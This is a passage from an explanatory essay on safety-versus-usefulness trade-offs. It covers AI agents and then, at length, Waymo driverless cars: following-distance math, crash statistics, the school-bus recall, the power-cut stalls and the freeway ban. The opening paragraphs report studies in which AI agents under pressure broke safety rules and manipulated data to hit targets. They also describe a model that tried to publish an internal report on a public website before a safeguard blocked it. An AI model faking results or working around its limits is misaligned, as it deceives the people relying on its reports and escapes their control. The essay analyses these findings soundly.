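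Newer models were not reliably safer. Five had lower violation rates than their predecessors, and four had higher ones. The two clearest changes were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that agents under pressure give up safety rules to finish their tasks.

Small differences in the situation can greatly change how agents behave. Agents manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a paper for a journal, but in only 4.5% when given nearly the same task for a grant renewal. The models were therefore able to report a disappointing result honestly, and better training might make them do so more consistently. Opus 4.7's violation rate of zero also suggests this, although it doesn't show how much useful work the model completed, since an agent that did nothing would get the same score.

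Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat rules as limits on which plans they can choose, rather than as penalties to weigh against the target. Ray and colleagues made a similar argument for simulated robots. An agent with strict limits will miss a target it can't meet within the rules, however valuable the target is.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026 for the company's own models, explicitly accepts this trade-off. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. In the clinical trial, a model that followed the code would invite 30 patients and miss the target. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide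 development from 2027.

The number of tasks lost to such a rule depends partly on whether the model can tell a workaround from a legitimate alternative. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Saving the report in another approved internal folder would have been fine. A model that gave up after the first failed upload would obey Microsoft's rule but fail a task it could have finished safely.

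## Driverless cars: caution, crashes and traffic flow

An AI agent that doubts whether an action is safe can usually stop and wait for a person. A driverless car can't always do that, because it may be blocking an ambulance at a junction. It also can't be perfectly safe while it is on the road. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a car with traffic on all sides can't guarantee that nobody will hit it, and that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot". A car that stayed parked would cause no crashes, but it would be useless as a taxi. Developers therefore have to decide how cautious a car should be, based on how much time and road space that caution uses up.

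### The safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. They proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, under which a car should never cause a crash, although other cars may still run into it. One rule sets the gap to the car ahead. It assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes hard, and that the car behind speeds up until it reacts and then brakes less hard. The smallest safe gap is

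*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

where

- *d* is the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the car ahead;
- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the car ahead;
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's reaction time;
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- *b* is the braking that the rear car guarantees afterwards;
- *B* is the hardest braking expected of the car ahead.

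The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), *a* is 2 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and guaranteed braking of 4 m/s², the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If each car is 5 metres long, it takes up about 45 metres of road. In an hour, 72,000 metres of traffic pass any point, so a lane can carry about 1,590 cars. Better sensors and brakes change the result as follows:

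| Reaction time | Guaranteed braking | Safe gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,587 |
| 0.2 s | 4 m/s² | 31.1 m | 1,997 |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,667 |
| 0.2 s | 6 m/s² | 13.7 m | 3,846 |

Every row of the table uses the same rule, but a lane of the best cars carries more than twice as much traffic as a lane of the worst. Most of the gain comes from better brakes. These figures are upper limits, since they assume identical cars in a steady stream with no merging or lane changes.

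For any one car, more caution still reduces the flow. The guarantee fails if the car ahead brakes harder than *B*, so a cautious designer might raise *B*. In the extreme case, the rear car treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. The gap in the first row then grows to 65 metres, and the lane carries about 1,020 cars an hour. With the better car in the last row, the lane still carries about 1,650 at the same level of caution. Engineers can therefore use an improvement to carry more traffic, or to allow for harder braking ahead without reducing the flow.

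Lower speeds can also improve traffic flow but increase travel time. At 10 metres per second, the car in the first row needs a gap of only 14 metres, so the lane carries about 1,880 cars an hour instead of 1,590, but every trip takes twice as long.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values such as *B*, because these values determine what drivers may assume about one another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates the rules into formal logic, notes that they allow assertive but not aggressive driving, and that the line between the two depends on what a society accepts.

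### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates that, compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries (about 3 instead of 58).

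The reductions vary by type of crash. The table covers crashes with any injury.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

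Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, including those in which someone ran into the back of a Waymo. A safe following distance keeps a car from hitting the one in front, but it doesn't stop an inattentive driver from hitting the car from behind. A cautious car that brakes unexpectedly could also contribute to these crashes, but the table doesn't show which car was in front.

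Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. People fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

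One criticism is that the average human driver is too easy to beat. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* objects that the average includes drunk drivers and very old cars without modern safety technology. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on current road safety, and that nobody has good data on how many miles sober drivers cover. Its figures suggest that replacing average drivers with Waymos would prevent many injuries, but they don't show how a Waymo compares with an attentive person in a new car.

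The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymos and human drivers in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymos, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's own analysis, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of the three cities, at 90%. The two analyses may differ in which crashes they count and in how they estimate the human rate. Both show that Waymos crash less, but the size of the benefit in a given city is much less certain. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human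 Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that counting miles could ever prove a car safe enough. They wanted driverless cars to cause one-thousandth as many deaths as human drivers, and calculated that proving this would take about 30 billion miles, over a hundred times what Waymo has driven. Showing that a car is safer than average takes far fewer miles. They also warned that any change to the driving software could introduce new faults, so the count would have to start again. Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software, some of which drove quite differently from the current one.

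### More assertive driving

The evidence on how much time passengers lose to caution is mostly anecdotal. Human Progress' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* quotes a report about Jennifer Jeffries, a San Francisco resident who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos. She used to avoid them for trips downtown, after one sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now finds that they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver.

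Waymo changed how its cars drive because it wanted them to be "confidently assertive", product manager Chris Ludwick told The Wall Street Journal in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). He said the company needed this to expand in San Francisco's busy streets, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. Some of the old caution probably added very little safety. For example, waiting several minutes behind a parked van prevents few more crashes than passing it carefully. But a pedestrian in the same article was startled when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front bumper. The car may have saved a second or two, but it left him less room if he stumbled or turned back.

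Waymo's crash figures show no sign that the new style made injuries more common. The table gives the reductions compared with human drivers at three points.

| Total miles | Serious or fatal injuries | Airbag crashes | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 170 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| 220 million (March 2026) | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| 271 million (June 2026) | 95% | 82% | 82% |

The first row is from an earlier Waymo update and the second is from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). A small recent decline in safety might not show in these cumulative figures, but a large one would. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% over the first 170 million miles and is still 82% over 271 million, so it must also have been about 82% over the latest 100 million, assuming the human rate stayed similar. At 4 million miles a week, the cars drove those miles in roughly the first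 half of 2026, after the move to assertive driving. However, better software may have offset some added risk, and these figures count only crashes.

### The school-bus recall

Dangerous driving can go on for months without causing a crash. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymos repeatedly broke this rule. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) describes cars that slowed or stopped, then drove on.

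*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, traces the problem to software released on 20 August 2025. It lists the 5 November release as the end of the affected period and reports that no collisions had occurred. The December recall was a software update for 3,067 vehicles.

The update didn't end the problem. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the Austin school district documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In December, Waymo said its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. By late January the count was 23, and Education Week (2026) reports that violations had continued after the recall.

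Making Waymo's cars more assertive may have made them less safe, but this is unproven. The fault arrived with a particular release while Waymo was making that change, and a car that stops and then goes too soon is behaving too assertively. However, the software might simply have misread the bus's signals, which could also happen in a very timid car. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has yet to determine the probable cause.

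The recall shows that a software release can make a car less safe in one respect without changing its injury statistics. Passing a bus might save the passenger a minute, but it puts a child outside at risk. The constraint should restrict the car here, because even a small chance of hitting a child outweighs the minute saved.

School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while pupils were arriving or leaving. That would have protected children immediately, but it would also have stopped every ride in the affected areas during those hours, including the great majority that never met a school bus. Waymo refused Austin's request, so its taxis stayed available but pupils remained exposed to a fault the company had not fully repaired. Cars that reliably waited for school buses would remove most of this conflict between safety and availability, because the only delay left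 would be the wait.

### The San Francisco power cut

Caution can also cause harm outside the car. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and it stays stopped until it gets an answer. Waymo introduced these checks in its early days "out of an abundance of caution", according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

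The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, with few problems in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive faster than usual and answers took longer. Even a small excess of requests can cause long delays. If the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and the cars send 12, then after an hour 120 requests are waiting and a new one takes 12 minutes to answer. A check that takes a few seconds on a normal day can block streets when many cars need it at once.

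Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The total includes stops due to ordinary traffic jams and other causes, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for permission. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymos manually at least 63 times.

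*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of disruption involving driverless cars during a power cut. An ambulance reached a call 40 minutes late because a Waymo was in the way. Another Waymo blocked a fire unit heading to a fire, and one public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who received about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day, spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, much of it on hold. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. It cautions that the power cut itself caused much of the disruption and that its staff were too busy to record everything.

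Waymo had to pay for the retrievals and lost an evening's fares. Its passengers sat in stopped cars or had to find another way home. But people who had not chosen to ride in a Waymo probably lost more time in total. If a stopped car with one passenger holds up 20 people for ten minutes, the passenger loses 10 minutes and the others lose 200 between them. Waymo pays for extra remote staff but doesn't compensate the people its cars hold up, so it has too little incentive to prepare for a rare emergency. The delay to the ambulance matters even more, because it could have led to a death, yet a comparison of crash rates would not include it. So beyond some point, making each car more cautious can make the city less safe.

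Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they need fewer confirmations, and set up an alert for sudden rises in requests. The cars still treat traffic lights that are out as four-way stops. If the new information is reliable, they can follow the same rule in less time, much as a shorter reaction time reduces the distance required by the following-distance formula.

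Other emergencies will need their own solutions. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco and several Waymos got stuck, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. The company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before it paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), but one car still blocked a flooded intersection. An earlier pause would have kept that street clear but left more passengers without a ride. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and to make data on stopped cars public. It still can't tell where most of the December stops occurred or how long they lasted, because Waymo treats the detailed records as confidential.

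### Freeway service

Waymo has lost much more freeway service to unsafe driving than to excessive caution. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo paused them in May 2026 because cars had driven into construction zones. A recall report in June described more than a dozen such cases. Freeway service resumed later in the year.

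On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed stretch of freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every state, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company said the Burlingame incident involved no injuries or collisions, and it has often cited its 95% reduction in serious crashes. But that figure excludes freeways, so it doesn't address the department's concern.

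Passengers mainly lose time. A 15-mile trip takes 15 minutes at 60 miles per hour on a freeway and 36 minutes at 25 miles per hour on city streets. Waymo loses customers who won't accept the longer trip, and still has to pay for software repairs and for tests with specialists behind the wheel. Road workers are safer in the meantime. A narrower restriction could ban the cars only from stretches with roadworks, but Waymo would need to know reliably where those are. The state wants proof that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them back on its freeways.
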